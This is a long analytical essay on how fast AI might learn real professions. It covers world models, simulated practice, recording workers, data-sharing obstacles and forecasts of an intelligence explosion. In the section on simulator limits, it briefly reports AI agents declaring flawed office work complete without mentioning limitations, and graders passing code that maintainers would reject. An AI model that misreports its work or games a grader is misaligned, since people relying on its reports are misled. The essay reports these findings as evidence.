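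AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours of training. After four hours it had played about 19 million, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 5,000 years. It needed far more games than a person does, but this hardly mattered because the 5,000 specialized chips that played them finished about 1,360 a second, and no game involved any waiting.

After training, AlphaZero lost none of its 100 test games against the chess program Stockfish. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it depended far more on judging which moves were worth examining. Human masters have similar judgment and can't fully explain it. AlphaZero also discovered on its own the 12 openings that people play most often.

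Chess suits simulated practice unusually well. AlphaZero had the exact rules, so a simulated game was a real game of chess with a clear result, and its developers could run as many games at once as their chips allowed. Most professions lack at least one of these advantages.

### Practicing in a learned simulation

When nobody can write down the rules of an environment, an AI can learn to predict how it behaves. A world model is a learned simulation in which an AI can rehearse actions. In outline, training with one works like this:

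1. The AI acts in the real environment, or its developers collect recordings of people acting there.
2. A network learns to predict what follows each action, including any reward.
3. The AI practices inside the network, choosing actions and receiving predicted results.
4. Reinforcement learning favors the actions that led to good predicted results.

As the survey *World Models* (2026) explains, the imagined attempts serve as extra training data. An AI can estimate how good a situation is by imagining H steps ahead and adding up:

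V = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1)r_(H−1) + γ^H V_H

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the predicted rewards, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and V_H is an estimate of the value of everything after the last imagined step. Each prediction builds on the one before, so errors accumulate. If every step had a 99% chance of being right, a 15-step sequence would be entirely right 86% of the time, but a 1,000-step sequence almost never would.

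*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu et al., 2024) tested a system of this kind on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of real play on each. The system used its world model to search ahead before acting and to reanalyze its earlier play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human baseline is 1, its mean score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29.

A few very high scores raised the average, and the system did worse than people on 11 of the 26 games. In Asterix it scored 61,810, against 8,503 for people, but in Private Eye it scored about 100, against nearly 70,000, and in Freeway it scored zero. According to an essay on the forum LessWrong, the worst failures were mostly in games that require long exploration or rarely give rewards. An agent that has never found a reward has no success to rehearse, while a person can often guess the goal from how the game looks.

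An AI can also learn a world model entirely from recordings of other people. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which was trained this way to find diamonds in Minecraft. Players must first gather materials and make a series of tools, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. An earlier version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learned the task by playing the game itself for up to 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play. Dreamer 4 had only 2,541 hours of recordings of hired players. It learned to predict the video, then learned to imitate the players, and then improved by practicing in its own predictions.

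In 1,000 games of an hour each, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, but found diamonds in only 0.7% of games. Experienced players find a diamond in about 20 minutes, so Dreamer 4 was far from expert. But an agent built on a general vision-language model, which only imitated the recordings, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Dreamer 4 therefore seems to have learned things from practice in imagination that copying did not teach, and the practice helped most with the hardest items.

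Two details of the experiment matter for other fields:

- Dreamer 4 learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions when only 100 of the 2,541 hours included the players' key presses and mouse movements. Videos of people at work rarely record exactly what their hands did, so it would help if a small amount of detailed data were enough.
- Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on ordinary play instead of selecting successful clips, because those would have made its predictions too optimistic. A simulator trained on a profession's published successes might have the same fault.

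The world model was also good enough for a person to complete 14 of 16 simple tasks inside it, such as building a wall. But its memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. Learning a slow profession this way would be much harder, because rehearsing a treatment that takes three months to work would require a model that predicts 20 frames a second to generate about 155 million frames in a row. People skip most of the detail when they plan months ahead, and a useful simulator would need to do the same.

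Researchers now use learned simulators in place of some physical trials for robots, according to the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026). *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) reports that one humanoid robot performed 22 new behaviors after human operators demonstrated a single task in one place and a video model generated the rest of its experience. The same paper warns that when the model predicts wrongly, the simulation may give no sign that a movement would fail in the real world. A robot could practice a mistaken movement thousands of times and succeed every time in the simulation.

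World models can also help when an agent is choosing an action. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) trained a model to generate a picture of what each action would probably lead to, and to revise its plan before acting. The benefits carried over to four environments the model hadn't trained in.

### Does imagined experience count?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks comparisons of how people and AI learn should include imagined practice. If someone showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 real games to learn the rules of chess and could have simulated the other 40 million or so, he would find that interesting but still consider the 40 million an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. People rehearse too, but they largely stop paying attention to their surroundings while they do, so rehearsal replaces new experience instead of adding to it.

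This is a fair objection to the claim that EfficientZero V2 learns as efficiently as a person, but it matters much less for how long an AI would take to learn a profession. Suppose a skill required 10,000 cases, taken one at a time, with a week's wait for each result. Practicing only on real cases would take 192 years. If 100 real cases were enough to build a good simulator for the rest, the waiting would fall to about two years, though the AI would still need the computing to work through all 10,000 cases.

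Patel proposes that a model could learn on the job through what he calls dreaming. After a period at a company, the model would write practice environments that resembled the work it had seen, train in them, and keep the changes to its weights. Patel expects dreaming to use enormous amounts of computing, and companies might each need their own simulations, so the cost could limit its use. He also calls the idea much more speculative than the other training methods he discusses, because the world is much harder to simulate than a board game. The model could rehearse only what it had noticed, so if it misunderstood why a manager rejected a report, it would practice writing reports that the manager would also reject.

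### Tasks that AI can repeat cheaply

Patel also asked why AI had improved more slowly at computer use than at programming. Computer use means operating ordinary programs and websites through the screen. Success is easy to check, since an online order either goes through or doesn't. But he thinks a task must also be "grindable" for AI to improve at it quickly, meaning that many copies of the AI can attempt it in parallel, from the same starting point, in an environment that resets exactly.

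Programming meets this condition, but a thousand agents can't all try the same purchase on Amazon because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitations of popular websites, though Patel described this as slow manual work. He expected rapid progress once AI could build accurate ones itself.

*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an AI system that creates practice tasks, rebuilds websites and runs many attempts in parallel. When no attempt completes a task, the system can save the software's state at the furthest point reached and try different ways to continue from there. This is a large advantage over practice in the world, where a surgical trainee can't return to the middle of an operation and try again. Models of three different sizes all improved after training on these tasks.

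The Chinese-language article *「假电脑」教AI用电脑，出的题连GPT-6 Astra都做不对* (机器之心, 2026) describes WildAWM, a project in which an AI agent invented 36 people and built a simulated computer for each, with files, messages and websites. Two models trained only on these computers improved on all eight outside tests. *False Prophets* (2026) discusses Qwen-AgentWorld, which instead uses a network to predict how software will respond. Prediction is less reliable than running real software but can cover more situations.

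Scores for computer use have risen sharply. According to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), people completed 72.4% of tasks in the original version of OSWorld, a test of desktop work, while the best model completed 12.2%. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) reports that the top score on a revised version was 90.2% by July 2026. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reported that the best models scored 98% on 52 tasks in web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint.

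Longer and more varied work is still harder for agents. The jobs in OSWorld 2.0 take people a median of about 1.6 hours, and in the benchmark's initial results the best system fully completed only 20.6% of them. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reported a much higher score in August, but that score may include partial credit, and the best initial score with partial credit was already 54.8%. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on six types of computer and phone system. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 68.5%, compared with 77.3% for people.

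In that test, the leading models beat people on Linux but trailed them by more than 25 points on macOS and iOS. This fits Patel's explanation, because developers can copy and reset Linux machines freely, while the macOS and iOS tasks need Apple hardware. But models may also have seen fewer examples of Apple's systems, and phones have awkward controls such as picker wheels.

The rapid progress is good evidence that easy repetition can make up for needing much more data than people do. But software is much easier to simulate than most other things, because an imitation website is itself a working website. Patel's examples of work that nobody can replay include starting a business and winning court cases. The results may take months or years, and no one can rerun a trial to find out which argument persuaded the jury.

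### Self-driving cars

Driving is a useful test because companies have combined simulation with extensive practice on real roads. In 2009, Google began the project that became Waymo. According to the LessWrong essay, Waymo's cars have since driven about 200 million miles autonomously on public roads, and the company trains its software on billions of simulated miles. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving system, and Tesla also trains in a world model built from video recorded by its cars.

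The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use self-driving to warn against extrapolating from AlphaZero. According to the summary of their case study in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, self-driving systems also improved through repeated rounds, but they took decades instead of hours. Safety and practical constraints limited how quickly each version could learn. In terms of the earlier model, each of the many rounds of learning to drive included waiting that simulation could not remove.

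The LessWrong essay replies that small onboard computers are part of the cause. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion weights at four bits each. The essay estimates that the human brain has about 150 trillion synapses, nearly 5,000 times as many. A network as small as Tesla's needs more data than a larger one and may never reach some levels of reliability.

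Byrnes doubts that size explains the gap. He thinks that if a known method could learn from 18 years' worth of games, videos and books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours, somebody would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The essay's author disagrees that it would be so easy, but accepts that some ideas are missing. He gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving. If that means continuous driving, it is still hundreds of times as much practice as a teenager gets.

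Byrnes seems right that hardware can't be the whole explanation. Companies also had to test each version cautiously because a self-driving car has to be much safer than a new driver. Self-driving therefore probably overstates how long an AI would need to reach ordinary competence. It is a better guide to how long people might take to let an AI work unsupervised in a job where mistakes can kill people.

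### What a simulator may leave out

Reed doubts that any simulator could supply the practice an AI needs for most work, partly because people's preferences often don't exist in usable form until they make a choice. Whether a new product is good depends on what millions of customers do when they can buy it, and no simulator can contain decisions they haven't made. He compares this to Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy alone, and the other players usually ruin it within five minutes of play.

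This is a strong argument that an AI couldn't perfect a new product without customers, but a weaker argument that it couldn't match an experienced practitioner, who can't know people's future choices either. A good shopkeeper has a feel for what customers wanted in the past, and sales records contain some of the same information. Even in Twilight Imperium, an AI could learn how strong players tend to respond by playing thousands of simulated games against copies of itself, although it might still misjudge Reed's friends.

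Reed's other reason is that scores in a simulation can rise without any improvement in real skill. For example, automatic graders have accepted programs that human maintainers would reject. Simulated tasks can therefore require a lot of checking. WildAWM's developers kept only 341 of 2,551 draft tasks. Among other conditions, at least one attempt had to solve the task, it couldn't be too easy, and several graders had to agree on the results. The success of the models trained in WildAWM suggests that such filtering works for software, where a grader can inspect the final files.

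It would be harder to filter tasks in a field the AI doesn't understand. Artificial Analysis examined 400 attempts at office work that AI agents had finished but lost points on. In 349 of them, the agent reported the work as complete without mentioning any limitation. An AI that can't recognize its own mistakes in office work would also be a poor judge of the court cases it simulates.

Transformer describes the resulting problem as a catch-22, in which an AI can't simulate a messy environment without understanding it, and can't understand it without data from the real one. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, told Transformer that a shortage of human experts is the main constraint on the work. But an AI could start by practicing in a rough simulator, then try a few real cases, correct the simulator's errors and repeat. Each correction would involve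 some waiting, so the time saved would depend on how many corrections the field required.

Surgery is fairly promising by this standard. How tissue stretches or bleeds does not depend on anyone's unrevealed preferences, so Reed's argument about markets hardly applies. Recordings of operations could teach a world model a lot, particularly if a subset included force measurements, as 100 hours of recorded actions helped Dreamer 4. But an AI might practice on simulated tissue that behaves slightly wrongly and find out only when it operates on a patient. Simulation could probably replace much of a trainee's early practice, but someone would still have to supervise many real operations.

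An AI can replay years of recorded prices as often as it likes, which makes trading look easier to simulate. But recorded prices don't react to the AI's trades, and other traders may change their behavior once a strategy becomes common. The AI could also easily mistake luck for skill. Suppose it tests 1,000 worthless strategies, each with a 50% chance of beating the market in any year. On average, about one of them will beat the market ten years in a row. The more strategies the AI tries on the same records, the more impressive its best result will look, even if it has learned nothing.

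Politics fits Reed's objections best. Voters may not know what they think of an issue until a campaign raises it, and nobody can rerun an election with a different speech. Simulated voters could help an AI rehearse debates and negotiations, but their reactions would be guesses based on what people had said before. An AI could check some of those guesses within days by trying messages on real people. Learning which alliances last or when to break a promise would take much longer.

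## How long would it take to gather real experience, and what do forecasters expect?

An AI that had read everything about a field and practiced in simulation would still need some experience of the real work. It could do the work itself under supervision, or it could learn from people who already do it. Learning from people could be very quick, because most jobs have thousands of people doing them at any given time.

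### A thousand people with cameras

In the essay for Forethought, Davidson estimates how long it would take to gather real experience if the whole world cooperated. For each job, 1,000 people would record their computer screens and wear cameras on their heads. After four months, the AI would have about 300 years of experience in each job to learn from.

He has in mind an AI that can learn from messy data and needs no more examples than a person does, so r is 1 or less. He expects AI to reach this point through a software intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress that begins when AI takes over AI research.

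Enough experience could also be recorded for a less efficient learner. At r = 1, an AI would need ten years of recordings to match someone with ten years' experience, and 1,000 people would produce those in under four days. In four months, they would produce enough for any r up to about 33. At r = 100, they would need a year. At r = 1,000, the top of the range suggested earlier for unfamiliar computer work, they would need ten years, while 10,000 people would need one year.

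The cost looks manageable for a large AI company. If it paid everyone's full wages, at $100,000 a year, each job would cost about $33 million, and 1,000 different jobs would cost about $33 billion. It could probably pay less, since the people would be doing their normal work anyway.

A camera also records things that experts don't think to mention. A video of the Russian physicist with the sapphire crystal would have shown him running the thread across his nose. By comparing 1,000 workers, an AI might find habits that correlate with good results, even if nobody knew they mattered. Video would still miss anything invisible, like the impurity in Fogbank.

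The 300 years of recordings from 1,000 people would contain far more rare events than any one person sees in a career, but no recording would follow anything for longer than four months. An AI could watch some architects design roofs and others deal with leaks, but it would not see which designs had leaked. Like any records, the recordings also would not let the AI test alternatives to what people did, so it would probably need supervised practice of its own afterwards, which would add to the four months.

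Some knowledge is specific to one job, such as how a company's billing system works and whom to ask when it fails. Davidson expects AI to learn this more slowly, by shadowing the person who does the job. Even if shadowing took the six months that new employees reportedly need, the delay would be moderate, because copies of the AI could shadow people at every company at the same time.

The copies would also have to keep what they learned. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, discussed this problem on Patel's podcast in September 2026. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, he said that models start to lose their general abilities after hundreds of small updates for a single company or task. Reinforcement learning does less damage, but it also adds less new knowledge.

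### The chip factory

Reed expects this sort of project to take years. He gave Transformer the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Suppose every employee wore a camera, narrated their work and helped the AI whenever it had a problem. Reed thinks the AI would first need months of this data, and that the first attempt to use it would fail. Developers would then need more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. He expects many small delays like these to add several years to an intelligence explosion.

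Davidson and Reed agree that the first round of recording would take months, but Reed expects more rounds. If each round of recording, training and testing took six months, an AI that needed six rounds would take three years to be ready, rather than the six months it would take if the first round succeeded. Neither has measured how many rounds a job requires. Self-driving cars needed many, though partly for safety reasons that would not apply to every job.

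The narration might help less than it seems, because a technician who had to explain every movement might work differently, just as Polanyi's cyclist rides worse when he focuses on his muscles.

Reed also guesses that without the internet as a ready source of data, AI companies would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labor to teach AI to program. Davidson's 1,000 people would record about 670,000 hours for each job, so even ten billion hours is about 15,000 times as much. Most of the difference comes from r, because Reed is thinking of present learning methods and Davidson of much better ones.

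Recording people at work would create much of the data that Reed says is missing. In a footnote, he imagines an AI company that builds its own factories and hires workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He says that this would be very expensive and that progress would still depend on how fast the company could expand into the real economy. He also credits Herbie Bradley with the point that jobs may change once AI arrives, in which case some recordings would go out of date.

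### What companies are collecting in 2026

AI companies already buy expert experience on a large scale, though much of it is examples made to order rather than recordings of ordinary work. In his essay *A Stargate for Data*, Will Depue estimates that they spend roughly $7 billion a year on outside data, not counting their own efforts, and he expects more than $100 billion a year by 2030. At $33 million a job, $7 billion would pay for recording about 210 jobs a year, and $100 billion for about 3,000.

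Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, hires experts to produce training data. Depue reports a rumor that, three years after its founding, it has $2 billion in revenue and a few million experts under contract. AI companies also generate data themselves. Transformer mentions guesses that they use around 20% of their computing for this, which would cost each of them billions of dollars.

Some employers are training AI on their own experts' judgment. Sarah O'Connor's *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes an experiment at the investment firm Bridgewater, which wanted a model to search news stories and financial documents for information relevant to its investments. Leading general models were right only about half the time, and better instructions did not help. Bridgewater then used its own experts and data to train a smaller model, which was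 right about 85% of the time. Ford similarly rehired veteran engineers to help train automated quality systems that had performed poorly.

The Bridgewater result is good evidence that experts can pass on judgment they can't put into words. But it covered one narrow task that involved only reading, and the experts probably had opinions about almost any document the firm showed them. It would be much harder to collect thousands of examples of how someone handles a strike or a failing factory.

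People who work on training data disagree about whether recordings of ordinary work would be useful yet. Peter McIntyre's company builds practice environments that teach AI models to resist attacks. This work requires experts in attacking AI systems, and he told Transformer that there are "only so many" top people to hire. According to Transformer's article, recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current training methods. McIntyre thinks this could change, but he expects companies that move too fast to produce "slop".

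Depue is more confident in present methods. He thinks they could already automate most knowledge work if companies had enough data, with physical work about three years behind. He therefore expects large-scale data collection to set the speed of automation, and recommends planning as if AI will keep needing a lot of data. This is a useful middle position because it implies that AI could master many jobs without ever learning as efficiently as a person.

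### Who might refuse to share their experience

Davidson's estimate of four months assumes that companies cooperate, and he is less sure of that than of how long the recording would take. Companies often see what their employees know as their main advantage over competitors. If an AI company trained on one firm's knowledge, it could sell the resulting AI to all of that firm's competitors. For this reason, AI companies now attract business customers by promising never to train on their data.

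Davidson suggests two ways around the problem:

- An AI company could buy the knowledge for more than the firm expects to earn from it, perhaps paying in its own shares. It could afford to do this because the AI would be useful across the whole economy.
- The AI company could train a separate model that only the firm may use. The firm would keep its advantage, but the AI would learn more slowly than if it could combine data from many firms.

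Both could fail. Some executives would rather run their company than sell what makes it valuable, and others might hold out for a higher price. A firm might not trust the AI company to keep its model separate. A reader commenting on *A Stargate for Data* argues that most large firms will refuse to let AI companies keep their data at all. The reader also says that many publishers that sold OpenAI training data in 2023 and 2024 now regret it because they think the data is worth much more.

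Davidson replies that refusal will not last in competitive industries, since a firm that adopts AI will pressure its rivals to do the same. This is fairly persuasive for an industry like accounting, where an AI company needs only a few willing firms out of thousands. It is much less persuasive for TSMC, which has few serious rivals in leading-edge chip-making. Davidson's and Reed's estimates may therefore both be roughly right for the industries they have in mind.

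Workers can also refuse to share what they know. O'Connor compares AI companies' efforts to collect this knowledge with the work of Frederick Winslow Taylor, who sent managers with stopwatches into American factories in the early 20th century to record what workers knew. Employers then used the results to dictate how to do each job and how long it should take, and strikes broke out. O'Connor thinks AI companies need more cooperation than Taylor did, because a manager can time a worker's movements without consent but can't extract an analyst's judgment that way. Employees who expect the AI to replace them have good reason to withhold what they know or charge a lot for it. Some trade unionists are already discussing how to use this leverage.

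Experts' refusals would probably cause more delay in small professions than in large ones. An AI company that needs 1,000 accountants only has to find 1,000 who will accept its offer, but if a skill has just 50 experts worldwide, a few refusals could matter a great deal.

The law may add delays. A camera on a doctor's head would also record patients, and a recording of a lawyer's screen would include clients' secrets. In Singapore, companies that use personal data to train AI must give people a specific notice, according to a headline in The Straits Times. Davidson accepts that the law may delay some uses of customer data, but he doubts it will make much difference overall.

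Cooperation would not help with results that take years to appear. Transformer gives the example of medicines that slow aging, which an AI might have to wait 60 years to evaluate. Both sides of the argument accept such delays. But they would mostly hold up new discoveries, because human experts have not seen those results either. To match an experienced doctor, an AI needs only what doctors have learned from treating patients for a few decades, and old medical records contain part of that.

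### Forecasts that start with automated AI research

Davidson forecast in September 2026 that AI will learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion. His forecast depends on AI learning at least as efficiently as people by then and on enough firms sharing their data. He does not say when the explosion will happen.

In May 2026, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in *Automating AI Research* that there was at least a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. If that happened at the end of 2028 and the explosion took a year, Davidson's forecast would imply that AI could do most work in competitive industries by about the end of 2030. If data problems doubled the length of the explosion, which is about the most Davidson expects, the date would be about the end of 2031.

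Reed gives no date in his May 2026 essay. He expects automated AI research to affect other fields much less than Davidson expects, but he doesn't think progress will be slow by ordinary standards, and he says the world will almost certainly be unrecognizable in 50 years. According to Transformer, skeptics in general expect AI to transform the world in perhaps five years, 20 years or longer.

### Why Patel changed his mind

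In June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel was one of the best-known doubters. He stressed how much expert data models need, and wrote in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that he was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) at least most of a decade away.

By November he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought it could plausibly happen as early as 2027. Patel (2026) explains the change in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He now thinks that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and that it will then compress many years of progress into one.

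He gives several reasons for thinking that AI research is already speeding up:

- METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as it had a year earlier. METR thought most of the acceleration was probably due to Anthropic's own use of AI.
- Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.
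- At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from about $1,000 of use a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August.

Progress in mathematics influenced Patel even more. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In the fall of 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel accepts that AI is still much better at solving well-defined problems than at inventing new theories, but he thinks AI research needs theory less than mathematics does. A company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training work better, and it can find out by trying the change.

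He mainly changed his mind about how soon AI will be able to do AI research. In June he had already described the companies' plan to automate AI research and have the automated researchers make learning more efficient. He had left open whether researchers that learned so inefficiently themselves could do it. The new evidence makes it more likely that they can, but it does not show that today's models need less data to learn a profession.

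Patel answered some of his critics 11 days later (Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). One critic, who used AI at work every day and had seen nothing like what Patel described, asked whether he had a real job. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He said GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editor's job. He added that GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, and he expects automated AI research to produce a similar jump within a single year.

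Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that AI can improve only at what someone can measure, and that finding good measures is most of the work. Patel suggested several measures of general ability, including how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also argued that learning methods carry over between fields.

The video game example is a weaker answer than it looks, because the best models already learn the simple games in ARC-AGI-3 from less experience than people need, and they still can't replace Patel's video editor. A company could choose a sensible measure and build a model that scores very high on it but still can't do most jobs. Harder games would be a better test, but they would still have quick results and fixed rules.

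Wu also asked where the data would come from. Patel replied that the data in Patel and Han's September study had improved mainly through better ways to filter text and create synthetic examples. AI researchers found these without being experts in anything else, so Patel thinks automated researchers could too.

This is a good answer for fields that people have already written a lot about. It helps less with knowledge that a company's staff never wrote down, because better filtering can't recover it. In an earlier Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel himself argued that models encounter the most valuable information only when people use them at work. He may still be right about 2030, but only if companies also share that experience quickly.

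### Kokotajlo, Erdil and other forecasters

On November 27, Patel published a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) writes that they mainly disagree about the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%.

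Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts differ because they disagree about whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, and weaknesses such as inefficient learning to "melt away relatively quickly". Erdil thinks the evidence for such a large acceleration is too weak to give it a high probability.

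Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. But his median date for full automation is 2040. Both men think a one-in-five chance of superhuman AI before 2029 is high enough that governments should be planning for it.

OpenAI cofounder John Schulman's forecast falls between these two. According to 张, he said in the September discussion with O'Neill that AI might be only three or four years from beating top experts at all mental work done on a computer. Beren Millidge, another participant, was asked what the most likely reason would be if no superintelligence had appeared by 2036. He answered that AI might do brilliantly on every test and still be unable to close the gap between simulation and reality.

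In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts much of what Patel says about engineering but draws a different conclusion. In October, Lambert predicted that AI would be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train large models. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models dramatically different in kind. If so, faster AI research would not necessarily produce models that learn much more efficiently.

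Steven Byrnes does not think language models will lead to superintelligence, and he expects a different kind of learner. His 2025 essay, *Foom & Doom 1*, takes seriously a scenario once common among AI safety researchers, in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing. Such a system might learn to run a restaurant roughly as a new owner does, by trying things and working out what went wrong, without anyone first having to collect restaurant owners' emails or build a simulated restaurant.

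This forecast depends on someone inventing the new learning method, and progress could be slower for many years before that happens. It also only weakly supports the idea that AI could master every field in days, because even an excellent learner would have to wait to see whether a new menu attracts customers or drives them away.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the effects of AI to arrive far more slowly. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk on their site AI as Normal Technology, divides the process into four stages: models gain abilities, companies turn these into products, people start using them, and organizations change how they work. According to the talk, the last stage will take decades and has barely begun even in software engineering.

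### What the forecasters disagree about

Kokotajlo, Erdil and Lambert disagree mainly about whether automated AI research will soon produce a system that learns new skills as efficiently as a person. Patel changed his mind about the same question, and Byrnes believes such efficiency will take a new kind of learner. Developers could help settle the question by measuring r in unfamiliar professions before anyone automates AI research.

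Reed and Davidson also disagree about this, but their more distinctive disagreement is about access to experience. Even if r fell to 1 tomorrow, they would still expect different delays from repeated rounds of recording and from companies' reluctance to cooperate. Progress in mathematics provides almost no evidence about either delay. A better test would be to record a few hundred people in an ordinary job and see how competent an AI became after one round.

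Some of the remaining disagreement is only about what the AI has to be able to do:

| Forecaster | What the AI would do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Most work in competitive industries | Within a year of a software intelligence explosion |
| Schulman | Beat top experts at all mental work on a computer | About 2029 or 2030 |
| Patel | Match the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
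| Kokotajlo | Surpass every human expert through an intelligence explosion | More than 50% likely before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% likely before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| AI as Normal Technology | Lead organizations to change how they work | Over decades |

Only Davidson's standard is close to the competence of an experienced practitioner, and most of the others are much higher. The Navy's Digital Tutor graduates outscored experienced technicians but were not necessarily the best network engineers in the world. An AI could similarly become a competent lawyer, nurse or factory manager well before it matched the best person in each field.

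Reed also sets a high standard. He doubts that an AI confined to a data center could cure Alzheimer's disease, design mosquito-sized killer drones or run one of the largest American companies. Almost no human practitioner could do these things either, so he could be right about all of them even if AI learned ordinary jobs within months.

The prediction of decades in the last row is about organizations, and it could be true even if AI learned most jobs by 2030. But if Reed is right that AI has to learn many jobs by doing them, slow adoption would slow the learning too. If a hospital waits ten years to let an AI treat patients, the AI starts gaining experience there ten years later.
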